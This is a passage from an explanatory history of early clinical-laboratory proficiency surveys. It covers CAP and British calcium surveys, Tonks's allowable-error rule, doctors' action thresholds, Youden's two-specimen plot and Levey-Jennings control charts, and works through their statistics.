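| Flame photometer, with lithium | 78.3% | 94.0% |

A flame photometer sprays the diluted specimen into a flame and measures the yellow light that sodium gives off. In the lithium version, the technician adds the same amount of lithium to every tube and compares the sodium light with the lithium light. A flicker in the flame affects both, so the comparison largely cancels it out. The lithium users' results agreed with the average somewhat more often.

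CAP had set its limits from the results themselves, at one standard deviation (3 units) and two (6 units). If results follow a normal curve, about 68 per cent fall within the first limit and 95 per cent within the second, however good or bad the laboratories are. The percentages in the table therefore cannot serve as pass rates, but their departure from the curve shows that most laboratories agreed well and a minority were far from the average. More laboratories than expected were close to the average, but 8.3 per cent were beyond two standard deviations, compared with an expected 4.6 per cent. If all 1,200 laboratories measured sodium, about a hundred were beyond that limit.

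CAP had left haemoglobin out in 1949, but surveyed it in 1962, 1963 and 1964. *Hemoglobin measurement in hospital laboratories*, by Skendzel and Copeland, reported these surveys in the American Journal of Clinical Pathology in 1965. The Comprehensive Survey also included haemoglobin in 1963 and 1964. Surveying the same substance annually let CAP compare each year with the last, though CAP's history gives no haemoglobin results.

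Skendzel and Copeland's paper put survey data into the indexed medical literature in 1965, two years before the New England Journal of Medicine report on small hospitals that Wagner and colleagues describe as the first to do so. The later report reached a much wider audience. It came from a June 1966 pilot survey of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, which performed very well according to Wagner and colleagues. CAP also used its 1966 data to argue that 95 per cent of testing was medically useful, in response to federal and New York officials who called a quarter of tests inaccurate. By then CAP had favourable results to publish, so its new openness is weak evidence that it would have published bad ones.

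In 1967 CAP began quarterly mailings, with the same substances at different concentrations each time. Until then a given substance might have appeared only once a year. CAP also required laboratories that wanted its accreditation to enrol. To meet federal rules that took effect in 1969, it raised the number of specimens for each substance to three per mailing, or twelve a year. A laboratory in the first survey had received two. Participation grew quickly over the same period.

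| Year | Survey | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | First chemistry survey | 650, of which about 500 replied |
| 1953 or 1954 | Second chemistry survey | 562, of which 473 replied |
| 1963 | First Comprehensive Survey | About 1,200 |
| 1966 | All surveys | About 2,600 |
| 1969 | All surveys | More than 5,000 |

R. K. Gilbert's analysis of the 1969 comprehensive chemistry survey appeared in the American Journal of Clinical Pathology in 1970. In the same volume, Skendzel, Hanson and Civin published *The 1949 College of American Pathologists Survey Revisited*. The title of their paper seems inconsistent with the statement in the College of American Pathologists' *In Further Pursuit of Excellence* (2021) that the 1949 results "were never published". Finkel and Rowen cite Skendzel, Hanson and Civin's paper as evidence that laboratories had improved significantly over twenty years, and it could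 hardly have shown this without the 1949 figures. CAP probably never issued a separate report of the 1949 survey, and released the results twenty-one years later, when they could be compared with newer ones.

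## Were the differences large enough to change a diagnosis?

The differences were large enough for calcium. In 1952 I. D. P. Wootton and Earl King, of the Postgraduate Medical School in London, sent portions of one serum to laboratories around Britain and asked them to measure its calcium. According to Whitehead (1980), in *Assessing the Analytical Quality of the Clinical Laboratory*, half the laboratories reported a result within the normal range, a quarter above it and a quarter below it. Wootton and King published the survey in the Lancet in 1953.

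A doctor would have drawn very different conclusions depending on which hospital measured the calcium. High calcium is the main laboratory sign of an overactive parathyroid gland, which a surgeon may have to remove. Low calcium can mean a lack of vitamin D or a damaged parathyroid. Depending on the hospital's figure, the doctor might have started looking for a tumour, prescribed vitamin D, or looked elsewhere for the cause of the symptoms.

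### How far apart the figures were

Whitehead reports only whether the laboratories called the calcium normal, high or low, but the split gives a rough idea of the concentrations behind it. Suppose that every laboratory used a normal range of 9 to 11 mg per 100 ml, and that the results followed a normal curve centred on 10. A quarter of any normal curve lies more than 0.674 standard deviations above its mean. Here that point is 11, so

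$$\sigma = \frac{11 - 10}{0.674} \approx 1.5 \text{ mg per 100 ml}$$

This is a coefficient of variation of about 15 per cent. About a third of the laboratories would have reported less than 8.5 or more than 11.5, and about one in twenty less than 7 or more than 13.

The estimate depends most on the assumed range, because halving the width of the range halves the standard deviation. If the laboratories had used 9.5 to 10.5, the coefficient of variation would be only about 7 per cent. But 9 to 11 is a reasonable guess. Elion-Gerritzen's Rotterdam doctoral thesis, *Requirements for Analytical Performance in Clinical Chemistry* (1978), collected the normal ranges of twelve hospital laboratories, which for calcium averaged 9.0 to 10.7 in the older units. That range would give about 13 per cent. Whitehead's fractions are also suspiciously round, and he was writing 28 years after the event. With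 the 9 to 11 range, the coefficient of variation would be 12 per cent if "a quarter" was really a fifth, and 19 per cent if it was three in ten.

The laboratories may also have used different ranges, and the title of Wootton and King's paper, *Normal Values for Blood Constituents: Inter-Hospital Differences*, suggests that this was part of what interested them. A laboratory that had set its range by testing healthy people with its own method would have had a range that shared its bias, so it could have reported the wrong figure and still been right that the calcium was normal. In that case the laboratories' figures would have differed by even more than the split suggests. But if laboratories had copied their ranges from different books, some of the disagreement would have come from the books, and 15 per cent would be too high. The correction is small unless the books differed greatly. If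 the ranges had been shifted up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg, the standard deviation of the results would still have been about 1.4 mg.

Even in the 1970s, a laboratory's normal range did not reliably correct for its bias. Elion-Gerritzen identified 35 cases in which a laboratory's results were clearly high or low compared with the others', and the laboratory's normal range was shifted in the same direction in only 16 of them. Establishing a range took a lot of work. Wootton, King and a colleague had tested about eighty healthy adults to establish theirs, and few hospitals are likely to have done the same for every substance.

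Wootton later reported a comparable test in *Normal variations in blood constituents* (1962). Thirty-six laboratories analysed a solution containing 5.0 milliequivalents of calcium per litre (10 mg per 100 ml). Their average was correct, but the coefficient of variation was 8.5 per cent. With that much scatter and a normal range of 9 to 11 mg per 100 ml, about an eighth of the laboratories would have called the calcium high and another eighth low, half as many as in Whitehead's account.

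Wootton does not say which survey these figures come from, so they may not come from the same laboratories. The difference between 8.5 and 15 per cent could have arisen because serum is harder to analyse than a plain solution, or because the laboratories in 1952 used narrower ranges than 9 to 11. With a range of 9.4 to 10.6, a scatter of 8.5 per cent would produce roughly the split that Whitehead describes. It is safer to put the coefficient of variation for calcium between 8 and 15 per cent than to rely on the higher figure alone.

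### How close the patient is to the threshold

The solution in Wootton's test also contained potassium and glucose, so we can ask which errors would have changed what a doctor did. This requires a decision threshold for each substance, the value at which a doctor acts. Elion-Gerritzen interviewed 63 senior specialists in internal medicine at twelve hospitals, nine of them Dutch. She asked them to imagine an outpatient with vague complaints and nothing abnormal on examination, and to name the values at which they would act, for example by repeating the test, ordering an X-ray or changing the patient's diet or medicine. The table compares the doctors' average answers with the results from Wootton's laboratories, on the assumption that those results followed a normal curve.

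| Substance | True content | Middle 95% of results | Values at which doctors act | Results that would prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium (mEq per litre) | 5.0 | 4.1 to 5.8 | Below 4.3 or above 5.4 | 23% |
| Potassium (mEq per litre) | 5.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 | Below 3.4 or above 5.2 | 35% |
| Glucose, not fasting (mg per 100 ml) | 255 | 186 to 324 | Below 58 or above 148 | Over 99% |

If the solution had been a patient's sample, a correct calcium or potassium result would have given the doctor no reason to act, but between a quarter and a third of the laboratories would have raised a false alarm. The glucose results were at least as scattered in percentage terms as the potassium results, yet almost every laboratory would have correctly led the doctor to suspect diabetes. The error would have mattered later, when the doctor chose a dose of insulin, because glucose results of 186 and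 324 call for different treatment.

The thresholds come from the 1970s and the results from the 1950s or early 1960s, so the percentages are approximate. Elion-Gerritzen remarks that a doctor's idea of accuracy depends on the laboratory he is used to. Doctors in 1952 may have learned to ignore a calcium result that was only slightly high.

The table also shows why the size of an error cannot by itself determine whether a diagnosis changes. If a patient's true value is a distance $d$ below the threshold, and the laboratories' results have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a randomly chosen laboratory puts him above it is

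$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is, as before, the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. Take the calcium scatter of 0.85 mg per 100 ml and a threshold of 11. A patient at 10 has a 12 per cent chance of a high result, and a patient at 10.75 has a 38 per cent chance. The laboratories are equally good in both cases. Surveys that sent out only specimens with very high or very low values would have found many wrong figures and few wrong diagnoses.

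A patient who stayed at one hospital was in less danger than these figures suggest. Wootton argues that results must vary less within a laboratory than between laboratories, because otherwise doctors would never notice the small changes that disease produces, and he says studies of both kinds of variation confirmed this. He concludes that doctors should treat differences between hospitals' figures "with great caution", but that the relative effect of a disease is much more likely to show up consistently.

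Doctors did not always take that much care. Elion-Gerritzen gave her 63 specialists two calcium results for one patient, equivalent to 9.6 and then 10.6 mg per 100 ml, and asked whether the patient's condition had changed. Forty-one said yes when both results came from their own laboratory, and 29 still said yes when the first came from another hospital. If two laboratories each have a standard deviation of 0.85 mg, the difference between their results on the same liquid has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.85$, or 1.2 mg. About 40 per cent of pairs of laboratories would differ by at least 1 mg when nothing had changed. In such cases, nearly half of these specialists would have mistaken a difference between laboratories for a change in the patient's condition.

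Repeating the test was the usual safeguard, and only 10 of the 63 said they seldom or never did so. A second test at the same hospital would probably reveal a one-off mistake or random variation, but not a bad standard solution.

### Tonks's rule

Results from other surveys in the same years are hard to compare with the British ones. H. E. Shuey and J. Cebel published a US Army survey in 1949, and Snavely and Golden reported the second of two Connecticut surveys in *The accuracy of certain common chemical determinations* (1951). Wootton lists the Army survey with four others, including the 1947 Pennsylvania survey and his own with King. He writes that the laboratories agreed very poorly in every one, and that the variance was sometimes "ludicrously high". This is good evidence that poor agreement was common, but it does not show whether Army laboratories did better or worse than civilian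 ones, because he gives no separate figures for the Army.

Even a full set of pass rates would have been hard to compare, because each organiser decided what counted as a pass. The Canadian biochemist D. B. Tonks proposed a rule that would give the same answer whoever applied it. He had surveyed 170 laboratories for *A study of the accuracy and precision of clinical chemistry determinations* (Tonks, 1963). Elion-Gerritzen credits Tonks, Skendzel and Youden with introducing the two-specimen graph that CAP's adviser popularised, so Tonks probably sent specimens in pairs.

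His rule sets the allowable error at a quarter of the width of the normal range. As a percentage of the middle of the range, for a substance whose normal range runs from $L$ to $U$, this is

$$A = 100 \times \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}(U - L)}{\tfrac{1}{2}(U + L)}$$

For calcium, the range is 9 to 11 mg per 100 ml. A quarter of its width is 0.5, which is 5 per cent of the midpoint of 10, so the allowable error is 5 per cent. For a specimen containing 10 mg per 100 ml, results from 9.5 to 10.5 are acceptable under the rule.

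People usually quote the rule with an upper limit of 10 per cent, although Elion-Gerritzen gives it without one. The limit makes no difference for calcium, but it does for a substance such as urea, which varies widely among healthy people. The urea ranges of her twelve laboratories averaged 2.8 to 7.5 millimoles per litre, so without the limit the rule would allow an error of 23 per cent.

The quarter is less arbitrary than it looks. A normal range usually covers about 95 per cent of healthy people, which is roughly two standard deviations either side of the average, or four in all. A quarter of the range is therefore about one standard deviation of the differences between healthy people, $s_b$. A laboratory that wants 95 per cent of its results to fall within the allowable error must keep its own standard deviation, $s_a$, to about half of that. As Elion-Gerritzen notes, this makes biological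 variation about twice as large as analytical variation. Independent variations add as squares, so healthy people's results at such a laboratory would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{s_b^2 + s_a^2} = s_b\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 1.12\,s_b$$

The laboratory's errors would make healthy people look about 12 per cent more varied than they are, which is tolerable. For calcium, $s_b$ is about 0.5 mg per 100 ml. Results from the laboratories in Wootton's test had a standard deviation of 0.85, which would have almost doubled the apparent variation among healthy people. A doctor using a range that wide would miss many patients whose calcium was abnormal.

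### What counts as a failure

The next table shows the share of results that each of four limits would reject for a specimen with a true calcium of 10 mg per 100 ml. It covers coefficients of variation of 8.5 per cent, as in Wootton's solution, and 15 per cent, as Whitehead's account implies.

| Limit | Results accepted | Rejected if CV is 8.5% | Rejected if CV is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Tonks's allowable error | 9.75 to 10.25 | 77% | 87% |
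| Tonks's allowable error | 9.5 to 10.5 | 56% | 74% |
| The normal range | 9 to 11 | 24% | 50% |
| Doctors' average action levels | 8.7 to 10.8 | 23% | 47% |

The first row has a real precedent. According to Elion-Gerritzen, the federal Center for Disease Control used a four-to-one ratio between biological and analytical variation in its surveys, and that ratio halves Tonks's limit. At a coefficient of variation of 8.5 per cent, the halved limit rejects more than three times as many results as the doctors' action levels do.

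Tonks's rule tests whether a laboratory is good enough for patients in general, including those unlike the one the survey specimen imitates, while the doctors' action levels show whether an error on this particular specimen would have caused a mistake. A laboratory that reports 10.7 for a true value of 10 fails by Tonks's rule, although the patient comes to no harm. If it reports 11.1 for a true value of 10.9, the error is less than 2 per cent and it passes easily, but the patient moves from normal to high. The failure rates in surveys like the Pennsylvania one are therefore not rates of misdiagnosis.

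### Limits based on what doctors do

Tonks's rule uses the differences between healthy people, but a doctor is trying to tell a healthy person from a sick one. The American pathologist Roy Barnett therefore asked clinicians and laboratory specialists how large a change had to be to matter medically, and drew up tables from their opinions. Elion-Gerritzen names him, with Campbell and Owen, as the first to approach the problem from the doctor's side. She extended the idea by interviewing doctors while their hospitals' laboratories analysed identical control sera.

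Her main objection to limits like Tonks's is that they are based on the width of the normal range. A laboratory that meets such a limit can tell the top of the range from the bottom, but hardly any doctor needs that distinction. Doctors need to tell a result at the edge of the range from one that calls for action, and the gap between the two varies with the substance. The specialists' answers support her. She gave them pairs of results from their own laboratory that differed by about half the width of the normal range. For calcium, 41 of the 63 saw a real change in the patient, but only 10 did for sodium and 5 for total protein. A rule that allows every substance the same fraction of its range treats these differences as equally important.

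The table below compares Tonks's rule with three clinical standards. Each figure is the smallest difference, in millimoles per litre, that a laboratory must be able to detect. Elion-Gerritzen takes this difference to be three times the laboratory's standard deviation. The Tonks column shows the result of applying his rule to the average normal ranges of her twelve laboratories.

| Substance | Tonks's rule | Barnett | Change that matters in a patient under treatment | Gap between normal limit and action |
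|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Potassium | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| Sodium | 3.8 | 6 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Chloride | 3.8 | 6 | 5.2 | 4 |

The last two columns come from her interviews. Tonks's rule is slightly stricter than all the clinical standards for chloride, but more lenient than her specialists' standards for potassium and calcium. Barnett's figures are more lenient than the rule for all four substances, though only slightly for calcium.

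The calcium figure in the last column stands in for zero. The typical specialist acted as soon as calcium passed the upper limit of normal, so there was no gap between the limit and his action level, and Elion-Gerritzen entered the smallest unit that a laboratory could report. She concedes that such requirements are extremely hard to meet but still recommends them as targets. No laboratory could meet a requirement of zero. If a patient's true calcium is exactly at the threshold, an unbiased laboratory will report a value above it about half the time, however precise it is. The zero does show that many doctors used the limit on the laboratory's report as their signal to act. When she asked what they considered normal, 31 of the 63 referred her to their laboratory's range. The column on patients under treatment is better evidence of what doctors needed, because she chose starting values outside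 the normal range so that its limits would not influence the answers.

Doctors also disagreed with one another. Some specialists considered a value worryingly low when others, sometimes in the same hospital, considered it worryingly high. For calcium, their upper action levels averaged 10.8 mg per 100 ml, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. So even with perfect laboratories, patients with the same calcium level would not all have received the same treatment. But the standard deviation among laboratories in Wootton's test was about twice as large, so the laboratories account for about four-fifths of the combined variance.

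A third approach compares the laboratory's errors with the day-to-day variation within one person. Elion-Gerritzen traces it to Cotlove and colleagues and accepts it for screening healthy people, but she thinks it leads to odd priorities in ordinary practice, because laboratories would need to improve their sodium and chloride tests as urgently as their calcium tests. She finds this "hard to believe" from a practising doctor's point of view. Biological variation nevertheless became an influential basis for setting limits. Westgard's *Quality Requirements* reproduces a 1992 European proposal that uses it to set limits for imprecision and bias. Westgard's *Consolidated comparison of chemistry performance specifications* includes both "desirable" and "minimum" levels of quality from a European database, so an organiser who adopts this approach still has to choose how strict to be.

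For calcium in the early 1950s, the choice between these approaches makes little practical difference. Elion-Gerritzen converts the recommendations of Barnett, Campbell and Owen, Gilbert, Cotlove and Steele to a common scale, and they all require a laboratory to detect a difference of 0.11 to 0.18 millimoles per litre. To do that, its standard deviation can be no more than about 0.15 to 0.24 mg per 100 ml, or roughly 1.5 to 2.4 per cent of a normal result. These standards are for the scatter within one laboratory, but a patient who changes hospitals needs the laboratories to agree about as closely. Even the most lenient standard is less than a third of the 8.5 per cent that Wootton's laboratories achieved on a plain solution.

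## Why did laboratories disagree even on simple solutions?

A weighed amount of glucose in water is about the easiest specimen a hospital laboratory could receive. Yet Buchta and colleagues report that results in the early American and British surveys varied two- to fourfold between laboratories, even on water solutions of the pure substance. Choice of method did not explain the variation, and in almost all cases there was "no evidence of bias". Most likely, many laboratories had biases of their own, some reading high and others low, so the errors largely cancelled out in the group's average but remained in the results each hospital gave its patients.

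A range depends only on the two most extreme laboratories, so a fourfold range does not mean that most results were wildly wrong. Suppose 59 laboratories measure a solution of 100 mg per 100 ml and their errors follow a normal curve. On average, the highest and lowest results will lie about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. With a coefficient of variation of 15 per cent, the extremes would be about 65 and 135, a twofold difference. With 26 per cent, they would be about 40 and 160, a fourfold difference. A single blunder could also produce a fourfold range while the other 58 laboratories agreed well.

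### Which causes remain

A water solution contains neither protein nor the other substances in blood that react like glucose, so these cannot explain why laboratories disagreed on it. Uneven specimens are also an unlikely cause, since a solution is easy to mix thoroughly before dividing it. If differences in method had been responsible, laboratories that used the same method would have agreed with one another and differed from the rest.

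The remaining causes are faults that can occur in any analysis.

| Fault | Effect on the results | Would repeating the test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solution weaker than its label | All too high by the same percentage | No |
| Oversized pipette, used only for specimens | All too high by the same percentage | No |
| Colorimeter set slightly off zero | All wrong, by an amount that depends on the depth of colour | No |
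| Wrong conversion factor on the laboratory's worksheet | All wrong by the same factor | No |
| Careless pipetting or timing | Too high one time, too low the next | Yes |
| Slip in arithmetic or copying | One result wrong, sometimes by a factor of two or ten | Usually |

The twofold differences could have come from the last of these. If a technician compares the specimen with a tube that holds 0.2 mg of glucose but calculates as though it held 0.4 mg, he reports double the right answer.

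Bad standard solutions fit the overall pattern best. Each laboratory made its own, so the errors would have been independent of one another and of the method. They would also have gone in both directions, since a standard made from damp glucose gives high results and one that has lost water by evaporation gives low ones. But the early evidence does not establish that standards were the main cause. CAP began selling standard solutions in 1951, and accuracy had hardly improved by its next survey. Either few laboratories used the solutions, or other faults mattered about as much.

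W. J. Youden, the statistician whom CAP later consulted, put more emphasis on how people carried out a procedure in papers on chemical testing from around 1960, which Ku (1969) reprinted in *Precision Measurement and Calibration*. He wrote that chemists have their "favorite precautions, short cuts, and prejudices". If chemists in two laboratories each follow their own routine, each gets consistent results, but the two sets of results may not agree. Youden also listed reagents of different ages or from different suppliers, instruments with different zero settings, and local humidity. All of these tend to shift a laboratory's results in one direction without making them more scattered.

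### Consistent results that were wrong

Youden illustrated the point with old measurements of the carbon in pure ephedrine hydrochloride. The example is useful because the drug's chemical formula fixes its carbon content at 59.55 per cent. One analyst's six results ran from 59.09 to 59.27, with an average of 59.15 and a standard deviation of 0.065. A second analyst's four results ran from 59.51 to 59.75 and averaged 59.62. The first analyst's average was too low by 0.40, about six times the standard deviation of his results, and he could not have detected this from their close agreement. The second analyst had listed only the results he considered acceptable, so his good average is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Both analysts' errors were tiny by the standards of a 1940s hospital.

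Hospital laboratories produced the same pattern with bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice. Doctors measure it in newborns because very high levels can damage the brain. *Interlaboratory variability of bilirubin measurements* (Vreman, Verter and colleagues, 1996) compared laboratories' results with target values at three concentrations. Four laboratories read consistently low at all three, six read consistently high, and four stayed within 4 per cent of the target. Each laboratory's values changed little during the study.

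Chance cannot plausibly explain those figures. If a laboratory had only random errors, its results would fall on the same side of the target at all three concentrations one time in four. Among 14 laboratories, that would happen to three or four. It happened to at least ten, which chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. Six laboratories were consistently high and four consistently low, so the group as a whole showed no clear bias in either direction, although the counts do not show how large the errors were.

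The bilirubin study shows that hospital laboratories can produce consistent but wrong results. It does not show how often this happened in the 1940s, because it came about fifty years after the first chemistry surveys and bilirubin is harder to measure than glucose in water, partly because light destroys it. Hulzebos, Camara and colleagues (2024), in *Bilirubin measurements in neonates*, still argue that newborns will not receive uniform treatment until laboratories standardise the test better.

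An earlier set of bilirubin surveys supports Youden's emphasis on technique. Blijenberg and Leijnse (1980), in *A Survey Report on the Determination of Total Bilirubin in Neonatal Samples*, surveyed fifteen hospital laboratories around Rotterdam three times. The coefficient of variation fell from about 15 per cent in the first survey to about 8 per cent in the third, which is a fall of about 70 per cent in variance. Blijenberg and Leijnse credit the improvement to discussions of technique, after which some laboratories changed theirs. If they are right, most of the original disagreement came from habits that the laboratories could change once they compared them. However, no control group took part without discussing technique, so practice with the specimens may account for some of the improvement.

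### Why repeating a test helps so little

A simple model separates the two kinds of error. If laboratory $i$ measures a specimen with true value $\mu$ for the $j$th time, its result is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + B_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $B_i$ is the laboratory's bias, which stays the same each time, and $e_{ij}$ is a random error, which changes. Let $\sigma_L$ be the standard deviation of the biases across laboratories and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory. If a laboratory picked at random measures the specimen $n$ times and reports the average, the variance of that average is

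$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose $\sigma_L$ is 8 and $\sigma_r$ is 3. One measurement then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64 + 9}$, or 8.5, and the average of ten has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64 + 0.9}$, or 8.1. Taking ten measurements instead of one therefore reduces the typical error by only about 6 per cent. Averaging measurements of the same specimen from different laboratories reduces it much more, provided that their biases are independent.

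| How the specimen is measured | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| Once at one laboratory | 8.5 |
| Twice at one laboratory | 8.3 |
| Ten times at one laboratory | 8.1 |
| Once at each of two laboratories | 6.0 |
| Once at each of ten laboratories | 2.7 |

The values of 8 and 3 are invented, but combined they match the 8.5 per cent scatter in Wootton's test of 36 laboratories on a calcium solution. The average in that test was correct, which can happen even when individual laboratories have large biases.

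In the model, the average across laboratories can be accurate even when individual laboratories are biased. When an organiser averages one result from each of $N$ laboratories, independent biases cancel in the same way as random errors, and the standard error of the average is $\sigma_{\text{total}}/\sqrt{N}$. For Wootton's laboratories that is $8.5/\sqrt{36}$, or about 1.4 per cent, so their average would usually fall within 3 per cent of the truth even if a typical laboratory had a bias of 8 per cent.

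"No evidence of bias" in a group means there was no large error common to most of its members. It makes some causes unlikely, such as a fault in a method that nearly everyone used or an organiser's mistake in weighing the glucose. It does not show that any particular laboratory was unbiased, and a survey of 36 laboratories could easily miss a shared error of 1 or 2 per cent.

### Youden's two-specimen plot

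To apply the formula, an organiser needs separate estimates of $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_r$, which one result from each laboratory cannot provide. Youden preferred to send each laboratory two similar specimens and ask for a single measurement of each, if possible on different days. He thought repeated measurements of one specimen made laboratories look more precise than they were, because one technician usually runs the repeats side by side with the same reagents.

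The organiser plots each laboratory's pair of results as a dot, using the same scale on both axes. He then draws a vertical line through the median result for the first specimen and a horizontal line through the median for the second, which divides the plot into four quadrants. Medians are better than averages here because a few extreme results hardly move them. Finally, he draws a 45-degree diagonal through the point where these lines cross.

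If laboratories had only random errors, a high result on one specimen would not help predict the result on the other, and about a quarter of the dots would fall in each quarter of the sheet. A bias shifts both of a laboratory's results in the same direction, so the dots for laboratories that read high move towards the upper right, and the dots for those that read low move towards the lower left. The larger the biases are relative to the random errors, the more closely the dots follow the diagonal.

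The arithmetic is short. If a laboratory's results differ from the two central values by $u$ and $v$, the estimate of its bias is $(u + v)/2$. The difference between its two results, $d$, contains no bias at all, because the same bias is present in both and cancels when one subtracts them. The random scatter of a single result is therefore

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{2(N-1)}}$$

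where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference. The 2 is there because a difference between two results contains two random errors.

The *Youden plot* definition from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) also allows two measurements of the same specimen, so the first two results from the invented Laboratories A and B can serve as an example. Laboratory A reported 111 and 112 for a true value of 100. Its estimated bias is 11.5, and its dot is almost on the diagonal. Laboratory B reported 109 and 88. Its estimated bias is only −1.5, but its dot is far from the diagonal, in the lower right.

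Youden added a circle to show how the dots would look if no laboratory had a bias. Random errors alone would put a share $1 - e^{-k^2/2}$ of the dots within $k$ standard deviations of the centre, so a circle that holds 95 per cent of them has a radius of 2.45 standard deviations. He drew such a circle for 29 laboratories that had measured the insoluble residue in two samples of cement. One or two dots should have been outside it, but 11 were. On his figures, 21 of the 29 laboratories were above the average on both samples or below it on both, where chance would have given 14 or 15.

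The shape of the cloud suggests where to look for the trouble.

| Pattern of dots | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Small round cloud | Errors of every kind are small |
| Large round cloud | Results are poorly repeatable, or the specimens were not alike |
| Long band along the diagonal | Many laboratories have biases, perhaps because the written procedure leaves too much to them |
| Compact cloud with a few dots far along the diagonal | A few laboratories do something different from the rest |
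| Dot far from the centre but close to the vertical or horizontal line | The laboratory got one specimen right and made a blunder on the other |

A laboratory with a bad result might object that it had received an unusual portion of the specimen. Youden replied that uneven portions would make a laboratory's first specimen too strong or too weak independently of its second, which would spread the dots evenly over the four quarters of the plot. A band along the diagonal therefore counts against this explanation. His argument is weaker if the two specimens were sent in one parcel, since a week in a hot post office could spoil both in the same way. Sending them separately would remove most of that doubt. In one of his examples, 14 laboratories measured potassium in two fertiliser samples a month apart, and their individual biases were still plain, which a bad day or a spoiled parcel could hardly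 explain.

The plot doesn't show what caused a bias, because a weak standard and an oversized pipette both move a laboratory's dot along the diagonal. To tell them apart, an organiser could send every laboratory the same standard solution with the next pair of specimens. If the band of dots became much shorter, the laboratories' own standards probably caused the bias.

Some laboratories may also get too much weight. NIST, the successor to Youden's Bureau, warns in its *Youden PT Analysis Supplement for OWM PT Reports* (2023) that if five staff members at one laboratory each submit results, that laboratory will pull the statistics towards its own results.

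Youden's approach assumes that laboratories differ much more in bias than in precision. He argued that differences in precision are usually minor and very hard to demonstrate. If six equally precise laboratories each measure a specimen five times, chance alone can easily make the largest of their standard deviations five times the smallest. He also suspected that some laboratories looked precise because they discarded results or repeated the test until the figures agreed. His examples came mostly from industrial chemistry, where he said equipment and training were highly standardised. The assumption is less safe for hospitals in the 1940s, some of which may have had much less skilled technicians than others.

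### What water leaves out

Hospitals that agreed on a water solution could still have disagreed on patients' blood. Suppose two hospitals have perfect standards and flawless technique, but the first uses Folin and Wu's filtrate and the second uses Somogyi's. Both report 100 for a water solution containing 100 mg of glucose per 100 ml. For a patient whose true blood sugar is 90, the first reports 100 to 110 and the second 90.

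The finding that method did not explain the disagreement is also limited, because the methods had very little opportunity to differ on solutions in water. The British survey by Wootton and King used serum, so the finding does not rest on those solutions alone, but measuring calcium in serum presents different difficulties from measuring glucose in blood.

Disagreement on simple solutions in water is more informative than agreement would have been. The error from a weak glucose standard would have affected every patient's result, in addition to any errors caused by the blood itself. Hospitals that disagreed on the solutions were therefore very unlikely to agree on blood, especially if technicians took more care with the survey than with routine work.

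There are exceptions. A technician who saw that the specimen was only water might have skipped the protein step and forgotten that this changed the dilution, a mistake he would not have made with blood. Two errors can also offset each other. Suppose a hospital uses Folin and Wu's filtrate with a standard 10 per cent too strong. It reports 91 for the water solution of 100, which is a poor result. For the patient with a true value of 90, whose filtrate would read 105 against a correct standard, it reports about 95. Correcting the standard would improve the survey result but raise the patient's reading to 105, further from the true value.

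Eckfeldt reports that some laboratories later adjusted their instruments until processed survey specimens gave acceptable results, and that this made their patient results less accurate. Like specimens made with plain water, the processed specimens behaved differently from fresh blood.

Serum is more realistic than water, but an organiser who uses it may have to judge results against the participants' average, which cannot reveal an error they all share. Youden accepted this when the purpose was to test a written procedure. He argued for judging a laboratory by its distance from the consensus, and blaming the procedure if the consensus was wrong. A laboratory that reached the true value while the others missed it had probably departed from the instructions. This approach is reasonable for a committee trying to improve a procedure, but much less so for a patient, who needs the correct figure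 whether or not the laboratory followed the instructions.

An organiser can recover part of the advantage of using water by dividing a batch of serum in two and adding a weighed amount of glucose to one half. He then knows how far apart the two halves should be, even though he doesn't know the true value of either. If he adds 100 mg per 100 ml and a laboratory finds a difference of 111, its standard solution is probably too weak. This method would not expose the error in Folin and Wu's filtrate, because the interfering substances add the same amount to both results and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

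## How did the findings create pressure for standards and law?

Within four years of the Pennsylvania survey, pathologists and chemists had devised remedies for several of these faults. Congress took twenty years to pass a law, and the 1967 law did not cover most hospital laboratories, although hospitals had produced the bad results in the early surveys.

### Charts, solutions and monthly specimens

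In 1950 S. Levey and E. R. Jennings borrowed the control chart from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart had advised manufacturers to take a group of measurements at intervals and plot the group's average on one chart and its range, the gap between highest and lowest, on another. A point outside the usual limits was a signal to look for a cause. According to Westgard QC, a company that trains laboratory staff, Levey and Jennings proposed measuring a patient's specimen twice. The gap between the two results showed how much the method's results varied. The average was less useful because patients' glucose levels differ, and those differences could mask a slow drift in the method.

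*Running of Standards in Clinical Chemistry* (Henry and Segalove, 1952) avoided this difficulty by recommending that laboratories pool patients' specimens to make a stable control material and plot a single measurement of it each time. Laboratories commonly set the chart's limits at two standard deviations either side of the average. Westgard QC notes that the chart laboratories still call "Levey-Jennings" is Henry and Segalove's version.

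Suppose a laboratory measures the pool once a day, and one morning a new bottle of reagent shifts every result by $k$ standard deviations. The chance that the day's point falls outside the limits is

$$P = 1 - \Phi(2 - k) + \Phi(-2 - k)$$

and the technician will wait $1/P$ days, on average, for the first warning.

| Shift in results | Chance of a warning each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 4.6% | 22 days |
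| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 6 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 50% | 2 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 84% | 1.2 days |

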